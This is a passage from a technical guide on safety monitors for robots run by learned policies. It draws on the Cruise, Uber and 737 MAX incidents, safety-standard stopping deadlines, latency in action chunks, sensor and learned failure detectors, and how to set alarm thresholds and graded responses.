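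California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the car still after the collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its workforce. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its inquiry in January 2025. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) cites the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. It reports no independent test of the update, so only Cruise's statement supports the claim that the car would have stayed still.

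### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The software involved was conventional automation written by engineers, with no AI. It is still the closest of the three cases to the arm pressing a bearing, because a faulty sensor reading drove the machine's motion.

Boeing added the software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When the measured angle was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

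Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor, a recently installed replacement, read about 21 degrees too high. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, began pushing the nose down. The captain used the electric trim switches on his control column to raise it, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived.

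The Lion Air sensor's reading changed when the nose dropped, unlike a frozen reading, but it was 21 degrees too high, so the measured angle was still high enough to trigger more nose-down movement.

The aircraft's software could compare the two sensors and show a message, AOA DISAGREE, on the pilots' displays. The message was advisory and had no effect on MCAS. On many aircraft, including the Lion Air one, it didn't work because a software error had tied it to an optional angle-of-attack display that many airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but planned to correct it in a later software update.

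A working alert might not have saved the flight. It would have shown the pilots that the sensors disagreed, but not that the disagreement was moving the stabiliser, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The pilots had a pair of switches that could stop the movement by cutting power to the stabiliser motor. The previous evening, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and reached Jakarta safely. In their written report, they mentioned disagreeing speed and altitude readings but left out the switches and the continuous stall warning. Mechanics did not find the faulty sensor, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

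Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after its left sensor failed and read about 75 degrees. This crew did use the cutoff switches to turn off the stabiliser motor, and then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer reported that the wheel wasn't working. The aircraft was flying very fast, which puts a heavy load on the tail and makes the wheel hard to turn. The pilots had permission to override the automation, but with the motor off they had no practical way to reverse the stabiliser movement it had already made. They later restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

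The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, with changes to the software, the pilots' procedures and their training. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA also required a working AOA DISAGREE alert on every aircraft.

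Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which one. That was enough here because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, so switching it off is an acceptable response whichever sensor is wrong. The comparison also requires the second sensor to be independent of the first.

### Three kinds of gap

The cases involve three different gaps between having information and using it safely.

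| Gap | Where it occurred | Change made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A warning without authority | The 737 MAX's sensor-disagreement alert | Disagreement now disables MCAS |
| Authority switched off | Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe | The brakes stay on while Uber's system drives |
| Authority used on a false picture | Cruise's pull-over; MCAS acting on one bad sensor | Cruise's car stays still after such a collision; MCAS checks both sensors |

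Uber's own driving system falls between the first two rows. It could apply the brakes, but its rules prevented it from braking hard in the most serious emergencies.

Giving a detector more authority is a sensible remedy for the first two gaps. It would not have corrected Cruise's mistake, because the collision software could already stop the car and moved it instead. A stronger MCAS would not have helped either, because every extra degree of stabiliser movement made the false reading more dangerous. In both cases the remedy was to restrict what the machine could do when its information was unreliable.

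The arm pressing the bearing combines a warning without authority and a false picture, as the 737 MAX did.

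## Working out how long there is to stop

A monitor that can stop the motors prevents harm only if its whole response finishes in time. For each fault, a designer has to check that

*t*detect + *t*decide + *t*transmit + *t*stop < *t*harm

Detection time runs from the fault until the monitor detects it. Decision time is how long the monitor or a person then takes to choose a response. Uber's one-second "action suppression" was decision time. Transmission time is how long the stop signal takes to reach the motor controller or the brakes, and stopping time is how long the robot then takes to come to rest. The time to harm also starts at the fault, so a second lost to slow detection matters as much as a second lost to weak brakes.

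The times on the left should be worst cases. If a monitor usually responds in 50 ms but takes 900 ms when its computer is busy, the designer has to use 900 ms. The time to harm should be the shortest possible for that fault. If the pressing arm approaches at 10 mm/s and its force sensor fails 20 mm from the bearing, there are two extra seconds, but the sensor could also fail just before contact, so the designer has to assume there is no extra time.

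### How the standards define the deadline

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calls this deadline the process safety time. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* defines it as the time from a potentially dangerous failure to the moment by which the protective action must be complete. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the time from the failure to the hazardous event. The two definitions differ when the danger keeps growing after the action. For example, a tank may keep warming after its heater switches off, so the heater has to switch off well before the tank overheats.

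ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The time to detect the fault plus the time to react to it has to fit inside this interval.

A third standard, ISO 13855, turns the deadline into a distance. It covers people approaching a machine protected by a device such as a light curtain, which stops the machine when someone breaks its beams. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

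*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*

*S* is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger. *K* is the person's speed, which is 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm/s for walking. *T* is the overall response time. The other two terms allow for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts and for effects such as measurement error or fading brakes. If *T* is 0.13 seconds, a reaching hand covers 260 mm before the machine is safe, so the light curtain has to be at least that far away. Each extra 100 ms of response time adds as much as 200 mm to the distance. An engineer who measures *T* uses the slowest of ten stops.

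In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the response time *T* begins when the safeguard's sensor responds, so the formula leaves out any time during which a fault goes unnoticed. It also assumes that people are at least 14 years old and are not running, jumping or falling, which limits its use for a robot in a home. The 2024 edition adds a term for the distance a moving machine travels during the response, allowing for any speed it gains before the stop takes effect. This matters for a robot controlled by a learned policy, because the policy's next command may be to move faster.

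### A deadline for the pressing arm

To calculate the time to harm, the designer first has to decide how much force counts as harmful. *Collaborative robot systems* (DGUV, 2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives a limit of 140 N for a hand trapped under the tool. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 adopted the same value. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, absorbed that specification. The gripper maker Robotiq reports that the limit for hands and fingers is still 140 N. It now appears in a non-binding annex to Part 2 of the standard.

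*ISO/TS 15066* doubles its limits for a brief knock that leaves the person free to move away, except on the skull, forehead and face (*Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). A hand caught between the tool and the housing can't move away, so the lower limit applies.

These figures are illustrative. The worst case for the pressing arm is a reading that freezes at zero just before contact. The force then grows by 200 N/s and reaches the 140 N limit after 140/200 = 0.7 seconds. If the reading froze at 4 N, the force would grow by 120 N/s and reach the limit after about 1.1 seconds.

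Suppose the monitor raises an alert one second after the fault. The force would already have exceeded the limit. If a person presses the stop button two seconds later, the force would by then be 3 × 200 = 600 N, and the arm would not yet have begun to slow.

The motors might reach their own limit first. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a new category in ISO 10218, Class I, for robots that cannot exert more than 50 N or move faster than 250 mm/s, even without any safety function. A Class I arm could not reach 140 N. A designer who relies on motor saturation with a larger arm needs to measure the force at which the motors saturate.

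Suppose the monitor detects the fault in 20 ms, decision time is negligible, and the stop signal arrives 10 ms later. The force grows by 6 N during those 30 ms. The arm then slows steadily to rest over 100 ms, so the force grows at half the original rate on average and rises by another 10 N. When the arm stops, the force is 16 N, which is above the 10 N target but far below the limit.

The 0.7-second figure combines the 140 N force limit for hands with the stiffness of a bearing. For hand tests, DGUV specifies a spring of 75 N/mm, whereas the bearing example uses 20 N/mm. If the robot arm hardly bends, pressing into the stiffer spring at 10 mm/s raises the force by 750 N/s, so it reaches 140 N in 0.19 seconds. The automatic stop still works, and the force ends at 60 N.

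A sharp tool shortens the time further, because DGUV limits pressure as well as force. The lower of its two pressure limits for the back of the hand is 190 N/cm². If the force is spread evenly over a contact area of 0.5 cm², 95 N reaches that limit, and the 60 N left after the automatic stop would produce 120 N/cm².

### People as part of the response

The two seconds for the person are an assumption. A web search found no measured response times for people supervising robots remotely. The nearest figure is the five seconds Cruise's remote staff had for connecting to the car, but that excludes the time needed to understand the situation and send a command.

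*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that people respond too slowly to handle many contact, balance and collision events, and leaves those to automatic protection on the robot. People are better suited to handling ambiguous situations and choosing how to recover, when there is time. The framework recommends measuring how long people take to take control under realistic workloads and network conditions. Even an unusually quick operator could not stop the pressing arm in time, because the one-second wait for the alert is already longer than the time to harm.

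### A deadline for a mobile robot

For a robot that drives, the designer can compare distances. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, reviews ways of checking a robot's proposed actions before it carries them out. His example is a warehouse robot whose learned planner proposes driving down an aisle to a pallet. The distance it needs is

*d*stop = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*) + *d*margin

where *v* is the speed, τ the delay before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. At 1.2 m/s, a delay of 0.25 seconds uses 0.30 m. Braking at 1.6 m/s² uses another 0.45 m, and the safety margin is 0.20 m, which makes 0.95 m in total.

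An obstruction blocks part of the robot's view, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor. The check should therefore reject the command, even though driving to the pallet is a sensible way to do the task. If the robot used an outdated map that showed the aisle as clear, the planner and the motor controller could both accept the command.

The robot in this example would probably not hit anything. It needs 0.75 m to stop, not counting the margin, so it would stop 5 cm short of the obstacle. The check fails because most of the margin is gone, and the margin is there to cover errors in the other numbers, which a slippery floor could cause.

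Slowing to 1.0 m/s would also solve the problem, because the robot would then need only 0.76 m to stop. Halving the delay to 0.125 seconds would allow the original speed, but with no margin. The permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer to the obstruction, so the check has to run again for every command.

The time condition is stricter than the distance formula. At a steady 1.2 m/s the robot would cover 0.8 m in 0.67 seconds, but its delay and braking together take one second, so it fails the condition. It would still stop just in time, because a robot braking steadily to a stop travels only half as far as it would in the same time without braking. The condition is therefore a cautious first check. If a design narrowly fails it, the designer can calculate the actual distance or force before buying a faster detector.

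### How action chunks and slow links use up the time

A policy that issues action chunks acts on old information even when nothing is wrong. It computes the whole chunk from one observation, so the situation may change before the robot carries out the later actions, as *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out. Inference latency, the time the model needs to compute the chunk, makes the information older still. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) includes both computing and communication time in this delay, and every action the robot executes is based on an observation at least that old.

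*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such delays matter by running three VLAs in simulation at 20 commands a second. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 produced ten actions per chunk, or 0.5 seconds of motion, and GR00T produced 16, or 0.8 seconds. The robot normally executed five actions before switching to a newer chunk.

A latency of 100 ms cut π0.5's success rate at placing a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s from 71.5% to 40.5%. When targets were almost stationary, even 200 ms changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. A developer who tests a robot only on stationary objects could easily miss the problem.

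The study compared several ways of handling the wait. In synchronous execution, the robot pauses while the model computes. In asynchronous execution, it keeps carrying out the old chunk until the new one arrives. At 200 ms of latency, switching to an asynchronous mode raised π0.5's success at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the robot moving, but doing so removes a pause during which a faulty arm would have stopped advancing.

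The table estimates how long a fault could last before it affects the policy's commands. It uses the latencies that Wen and colleagues give for three computer systems, based on measured computing times and assumed network delays. The robot runs asynchronously, executing five actions from each chunk. If the fault occurs just after the cameras capture an image, the robot executes five more actions before the next image and then has to wait for the model. The last column multiplies the total time by the pressing arm's 200 N/s.

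| Where the policy runs | Latency | Longest wait for an informed command | Force added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby server over Wi-Fi | 37.8 ms | 0.30 s | 60 N |
| Computer on the robot | 72.8 ms | 0.35 s | 70 N |
| Cloud server over a slow link | 217.9 ms | 0.50 s | 100 N |

The nearby server responds sooner than the onboard computer because its processor is faster. The cloud link takes up most of the 0.7 seconds available, and exceeds the 0.19 seconds available for a trapped hand. A reaching hand moving at 2 m/s would travel 0.44 m during the cloud latency alone. Even after these waits, the robot stops only if the policy responds correctly to the fault once it appears in an observation, which most policies have not learned to do. A stop that bypasses the policy avoids the wait.

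Latency also varies with the model, the hardware and the software around it. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 150 ms for π0.5 and 206 ms for the smaller SmolVLA. It also reports that real-time chunking, a method that smooths the transition between chunks, multiplied π0.5's computation time by 1.79. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) introduced that method in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* and used it to light a match with delays of more than 300 ms. A robot can therefore do delicate work smoothly while acting on information that is too old for an emergency stop.

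Executing fewer actions from each chunk makes the robot more responsive. But according to *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), it also requires more computing and more frequent changes between separately generated chunks. Even then, the unused actions remain in the queue.

### Cancelling commands already in the queue

A monitor that only blocks new chunks lets the robot finish the current one. If the robot executes 20 actions a second and has ten left in the queue, the pressing arm could advance for another 0.5 seconds and add 100 N. With 16 left, it could advance for 0.8 seconds and add 160 N, which alone exceeds the hand limit. Neither estimate includes the time taken to detect the fault.

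Robots do run on into the rest of a chunk. In real-world experiments in *When to Switch* (2026), a robot set to execute five actions per request executed about seven, because the next chunk usually arrived after the old one had run out. With 20 actions per request, the queue lasted several times longer than the latency, and the robot no longer paused after the first request. A long queue prevents pauses when the network is slow, but it also keeps the robot moving on old commands for longer if the network fails.

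An emergency stop therefore has to empty the queue and reject any chunk the policy was already computing. On the slow cloud link, such a chunk could arrive up to 0.22 seconds after the stop and set the arm moving again. Numbering each request is a simple way to identify chunks requested before the stop.

If the monitor runs in the cloud, its stop signal has to cross the same link as the commands. If the connection drops, there is no limit on how long the signal takes to arrive. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends keeping safety-critical protection on the robot, so that it still works when remote services fail.

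### What to write down for each fault

The same framework lists five things to specify for every condition a monitor checks: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. The table gives all five for three faults, again with illustrative values.

| | Pressing arm: frozen force reading | Mobile robot: obstructed aisle | Cloud policy: outdated commands |
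|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The force reading is current | The floor is clear for the full stopping distance | Each command rests on a recent observation |
| Signal and update rate | Time since the last new measurement, every 1 ms | Clear distance minus its uncertainty, every 50 ms | Age of the observation behind each command, every 50 ms |
| Threshold | 15 ms | 0.95 m at 1.2 m/s; recalculate for other speeds | 0.5 s |
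| Response and deadline | Empty the queue and stop the arm; at rest within 130 ms of the fault | Reject the command and brake; braking starts within 0.25 s | Empty the queue and stop the robot; at rest within 150 ms of the threshold |
| Authority | The arm's controller stops it; a technician confirms the repair | The robot's controller brakes it; a floor supervisor clears the aisle | The robot's controller stops it; the operator confirms that the link works |

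The third threshold comes from the latency figures. When the robot uses the slow cloud link and executes five actions from each chunk, the oldest command in normal operation is based on an observation about 0.45 seconds old. A threshold of 0.4 seconds would therefore stop a healthy robot in every cycle, while one of 2 seconds would allow a long series of outdated commands.

In each column, the robot's own controller makes the urgent decision and a person makes the slower one about what happens next. If the arm's controller had to wait for the technician's approval before stopping, it could not meet the 130 ms deadline.

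The monitor can fail too, so the designer has to specify what the robot does when the monitor stops reporting. The deadlines need recalculating whenever the tool, the payload, the speed or the computer that runs the policy changes. If a heavier load cut the mobile robot's deceleration from 1.6 to 1.2 m/s², the robot would need 1.10 m to stop from the same speed.

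## Choosing a fault detector and setting its threshold

The pressing arm's deadline was based on a monitor detecting the frozen force reading in 20 ms, but only some detectors are that fast. Checks on the sensors are simple and take milliseconds. Monitors that watch the policy can detect failures that happen while every sensor is working, but they are slower and make more mistakes.

### Checking the sensors

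A heartbeat is a signal that a sensor's program sends at regular intervals. If several beats in a row are missing, the monitor reports a fault. This detects a crashed program or a cut cable. It would miss the pressing arm's fault if the beat came from the software that reads the sensor, because that software is still running and passing on the old value.

A timestamp check measures the age of the last reading. With the 15 ms threshold in the arm's specification and a check every millisecond, the monitor would detect the frozen reading within about 16 ms. The timestamp has to come from the sensor, because if the software that relays the reading adds a new timestamp to each message, a force measured ten seconds ago will look current.

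A stuck-value test checks for exact repeats, which are suspicious because most sensors are slightly noisy. The number of repeats to allow depends on the sensor. Suppose a healthy force sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and has an even chance of repeating its previous value each time. Ten repeats in a row would occur about once every two seconds, but 40 only about once in 70 years. Waiting for 40 repeats takes 40 ms, during which the arm adds 8 N of force. These figures assume independent readings, but a coarse sensor on an idle arm may repeat the same value for much longer.

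Range and rate checks reject physically implausible readings. A range check might have caught the 75-degree reading on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, but the 21-degree error on the Lion Air aircraft would have been harder to rule out. The pressing arm's true force can change by only 0.2 N per millisecond, so a jump of 5 N suggests a loose connection or an unexpected collision. A reading frozen at a plausible value, such as 4 N, passes both checks.

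The monitor needs a second measurement to detect a sensor value that is wrong but plausible. A second force sensor gives the most direct comparison, although a knock or a power fault could affect both sensors. The monitor could also use motor current, which rises as the arm pushes harder. Suppose it can estimate contact force from motor current to within 15 N, and reports a fault when the estimate and the sensor reading differ by more than 20 N. If the reading froze at zero, the true force could rise to 35 N over 0.175 seconds before the monitor reported a fault. With the signalling and stopping times used earlier, the force would reach about 47 N by the time the arm stopped. That is well below the 140 N limit for a hand, though it might damage the part.

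Slow drift is the hardest of these faults to detect. A sensor that reads 5 N too low would make the arm press at 15 N instead of 10 N, and this comparison would never reveal it. A better test is to read the sensor between parts, when the tool is touching nothing and the contact force should be zero.

| Check | Detects | Delay for the pressing arm | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Crashed program, cut cable | A few missed beats | Old values from a program that is still running |
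| Timestamp age | Frozen or late readings | About 16 ms | Wrong values with current timestamps |
| Stuck-value test | Frozen readings, whatever their timestamps | 40 ms | Wrong values that still vary |
| Range and rate limits | Impossible values and sudden jumps | 1 ms | Frozen readings, drift |
| Second force sensor | Errors in one sensor, including drift | 10 ms with a 2 N tolerance | Errors common to both |
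| Motor-current estimate | Large errors during contact | Up to 0.175 s | Errors of a few newtons |
| Zero check between parts | Drift | Until the tool is next free | Faults that begin during a stroke |

The delays are illustrative. A designer can combine several checks, since each requires little computation. The pressing arm needs at least the timestamp check and the zero check.

### Erratic and stalled policies

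When a VLA pressed a misaligned plug against the rim of its socket, no sensor had failed, so sensor checks would not have detected the problem. Detecting that kind of failure requires monitoring what the policy does.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that checks for two kinds of failure. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, for example by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a stalled failure, the policy's actions are consistent but do not advance the task.

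Sentinel detects erratic behaviour by comparing overlapping action chunks. A policy may plan 16 actions, carry out eight and then plan again, so two successive chunks contain predictions for the same moments. Sentinel samples many possible chunks each time the policy plans and measures how far the two sets of predictions differ. It compares sets because a single pair of chunks can differ by chance when the policy has several good options. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

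To detect stalled progress, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, based on a video of the run so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because stalled failures do not need immediate intervention.

In a test on a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. It took 9.6 seconds on average to detect a failure. Because the test was so small, the results are statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 69% and a false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

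The pressing arm shows a weakness in this division of labour. With a frozen force reading, the policy may issue the same steady push each time, so its chunks are consistent and the check for erratic behaviour detects nothing. Only the vision-language model could then catch the fault, and its result would arrive about 13 seconds after the force had passed the hand limit. Suh and colleagues' frozen wrist camera poses a similar problem, since the policy's commands were nearly normal at first. Faults that produce consistent behaviour can also be urgent, so there is good reason to keep the sensor checks even when a robot has a learned monitor.

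### Newer detectors for VLAs

Sampling many chunks is slow with a large VLA, so several newer monitors use the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on both successful and failed runs to turn these features into a failure score. Computing the score adds less than a millisecond per decision. On simulated tasks it was not trained on, the monitor's average AUROC was 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

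*SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the part before anything went wrong. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead marks when each failure began in a small share of the training runs. On unfamiliar tasks with the VLA π0, its detector reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for *SAFE*. At its most accurate threshold, its alarms came before the average start of failure. But with OpenVLA, the better of *FailureSpot*'s two versions scored only 0.56.

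A detector's score can also change a lot between tests. With OpenVLA on unfamiliar tasks, *SAFE*'s simpler version scored 0.73 in the original study and 0.55 when Ma and colleagues tested it. The original study trained it on seven tasks and the later one on only three, which may account for some of the drop. Developers will therefore probably need to repeat the evaluation on their own robot and tasks.

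Failed runs are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and some detectors don't need them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) trains a detector on successful runs alone and reports better results than Sentinel's check for erratic behaviour. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine two measures: how far the policy's features lie from those it produced on its training data, and how much successive chunks disagree, relative to the robot's speed. The combination adds only 1–2% to the policy's computing time. It can miss failures in which the policy confidently stops or ignores an instruction, and Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

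*OGAM* (2026) monitors whether a VLA is attending to the object named in the instruction. In most of the failures it misses, the policy attends to the right object but fails to grasp or place it properly. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk that a proposed action would create, so it can give a warning before the robot carries out the action.

The table gives results for monitors at a chosen threshold, which matter more to a designer than AUROC.

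| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (Agia and colleagues) | Real robot pushing a chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s on average |
| VLA-FAIL (Seligmann and colleagues) | Real robot handling blocks, with the VLA X-VLA | 52% | 0% | Not reported at this threshold |
| *OGAM* | Four VLAs given reworded instructions | 87–100% | 3–5% | Median of 5–12 s |
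| Sparse-feature monitor (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*) | π0.5, 77 failures and 88 successes | 95–99%, depending on the version | 3–6% | Median of 10–25 steps after the failure begins |

The tests differ too much to rank the detectors. False alarms can also be far more common than in these examples. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a detector called FIPER, whose weakest result was on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block. It avoided false alarms in only 44% of successful runs on that task. Every other method in the comparison scored below 40% on at least one task, either for detecting failures or for avoiding false alarms.

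A fault monitor has less failure data to learn from on real robots than in simulators. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, an operator usually stops a failing robot early, so only about two seconds of the recording show the failure.

### A high score with too many warnings

Mahato and Ren (2026) show in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* how a monitor can score well and still be unsuitable for stopping a robot. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, recorded activity inside its network at every step, and fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates from this activity whether a failure is near.

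The researchers trained the probe on runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. On failed runs of that kind, it separated the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. The test reused the tasks and starting positions from training, so it is weak evidence of how the probe would perform in new situations. When the researchers instead shifted the image to imitate camera jitter, the AUROC on failed runs fell to 0.689.

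The warning threshold was set so that 5% of steps in episodes with unaltered images would exceed it, and a warning began only after two steps in a row exceeded it. Even so, the monitor started an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. The warnings covered only 2.63% of the steps, but an episode has hundreds of steps, so even a small rate per step can produce several warnings per episode.

This figure comes from the same episodes used to set the threshold, so the rate on new episodes could differ. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images in the main runs. Still, at this rate, 100 episodes would produce 332 warnings. That is manageable if the warnings are only logged, but if each one stopped the robot and a person needed one minute to restart it, the restarts would take about five and a half hours.

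### When faults are rare

Even a monitor with few false alarms can produce mostly false stops, because healthy episodes vastly outnumber faulty ones. Suppose a fault occurs in one episode in 1,000, and the monitor detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of healthy episodes. In 100,000 episodes:

- 100 have a fault, and the monitor stops 95 of them
- 99,900 are healthy, and the monitor stops 1,998 of them

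Only 95 of the 2,093 stops, about 4.5%, are justified. A robot running 500 episodes a day would make about ten false stops a day and have one real fault every two days.

The justified share depends heavily on how common the fault is. The table keeps detection at 95%.

| Episodes with a fault | Justified stops at 2% false alarms | Justified stops at 0.2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 98% |
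| 1 in 100 | 32% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 32% |

Test sets for learned monitors often contain nearly as many failures as successes. In the sparse-feature test, about 97% of the alarms from a monitor with 99% detection and 3% false alarms would be correct. With one fault in 1,000 episodes, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. The first row of the table may be closer to the situation of a VLA that often fails its tasks, while the last row applies to a sensor that rarely breaks.

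### Reducing false stops

A persistence test can reduce false stops by ignoring an alarm unless it lasts. The delay this adds depends on how often the monitor checks. Requiring three bad timestamp checks in a row adds 2 ms, during which the pressing arm's force would grow by 0.4 N. *OGAM* requires its signal to last three seconds, during which the force would grow by 600 N. A persistence test also works poorly when the cause of the false alarm lasts as long as the test, as glare on a camera might.

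Averaging recent scores has a similar effect. Seligmann and colleagues give each new measure of disagreement between chunks a weight of one tenth, so after a sudden change, the average takes seven updates to get halfway to the new value. That is 1.75 seconds if the policy issues a chunk every quarter of a second. They found that more smoothing generally made detection more accurate but later.

Another approach is to choose the acceptable false-alarm rate first and derive the threshold from it. Conformal prediction does this using successful runs. In a simple version, the designer records the highest score from each of *n* successful runs and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the threshold is the score in position

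⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 20 runs and α = 0.05, the position is 20, so the highest score becomes the threshold. One unusual run can then set it so high that the monitor misses many failures. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated on 20 runs and give this as a reason for some of their low detection rates.

The formula requires more runs for a stricter limit on the false-alarm rate, at least 19 for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. Agia and colleagues used only ten for their real robot, so the lowest limit they could guarantee was about 9%.

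*SAFE* uses a threshold that varies during the run, because a score that is normal near the end of a task may indicate a fault at the start. A conformal threshold adds no fixed waiting time, but a rising score takes longer to reach a higher threshold. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, so a new tool or different lighting can invalidate it.

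A two-stage response makes it safer to wait for confirmation of a fault. The robot slows down at the first alarm and stops only if a second check confirms the fault. If the pressing arm slowed to a tenth of its speed, its force would grow at 20 N/s instead of 200 N/s. A three-second confirmation would then add 60 N, leaving the force well below 140 N. A false alarm would delay the work by 2.7 seconds.

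Suppose, optimistically, that the second check clears nine in ten false alarms and keeps every real one. The false-stop rate then falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the share of stops that are justified rises from 4.5% to 32%. The robot that runs 500 episodes a day would make one false stop a day instead of ten. But slowing down would not protect a trapped hand for three seconds, because the force against the stiffer spring used for hand tests would still grow by 75 N/s and pass the limit in under two seconds.

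### The case for monitors that only advise

These numbers support a serious argument that learned monitors should advise people but have no control authority. When 21 of every 22 stops are false, the robot produces less and its operators learn to disregard stops. An operator who resets the robot without checking it will be right about 95% of the time, but will also restart it after a real fault.

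False stops can be dangerous. A mobile robot that halts in an aisle may block a forklift, and an arm that halts during a lift leaves a load hanging. Uber added its one-second delay for a similar reason. *RESCUE* provides the most direct evidence, finding that acting on alarms brought no overall benefit.

People also defeat safeguards that get in their way. HVBG, the predecessor of the German accident insurers' body DGUV, estimated in 2006 that workers had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, some of them permanently. Those factories did not use learned policies, but frequent false stops would give workers the same motive to bypass a robot's monitor. A bypassed monitor may be worse than none, because a manager who does not know about the bypass will still rely on the monitor.

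An advisory monitor avoids these problems, so engineers can set a lower threshold, collect several warnings per episode and use them to find patterns or select runs for retraining. Many developers of learned monitors intend them for this kind of use. Seligmann and colleagues, for example, propose a system in which a human operator takes over after an alarm.

### Matching the response to the evidence and the harm

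The argument for advisory monitors is convincing when the evidence of a fault is weak and the possible harm is minor. It is much less convincing when a timestamp shows that a force reading is out of date, because that check is rarely wrong and the harm may occur before a person can respond.

A designer can compare the two possible mistakes directly. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is correct, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of a false stop, then stopping is worthwhile when

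*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

With *p* at 4.5%, the harm has to be at least 21 times as bad as a false stop to justify stopping. A crushed hand certainly meets that condition, but a scratched housing probably doesn't. The same alarm can therefore justify a stop when someone is within reach and only a slower speed when nobody is. *RESCUE* compares interventions by the cost of completing the task, so its results are a better guide to preventing equipment damage than to preventing injury.

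| Evidence | Nobody within reach, minor damage likely | Person within reach, or serious damage likely |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm from a learned monitor | Record it | Slow down and alert a person; stop if the harm could come before confirmation |
| An alarm that lasts, or that a second check confirms | Slow down and alert a person | Stop |
| A sensor check that is almost never wrong | Stop before the next contact | Stop immediately |

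Grading responses this way also gives people less reason to bypass the monitor, because most false alarms only slow the work for a few seconds. But it requires a sensor that detects whether a person is nearby. If that sensor fails, the robot has to use the responses in the right-hand column.

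## Giving the detector power over the robot's commands

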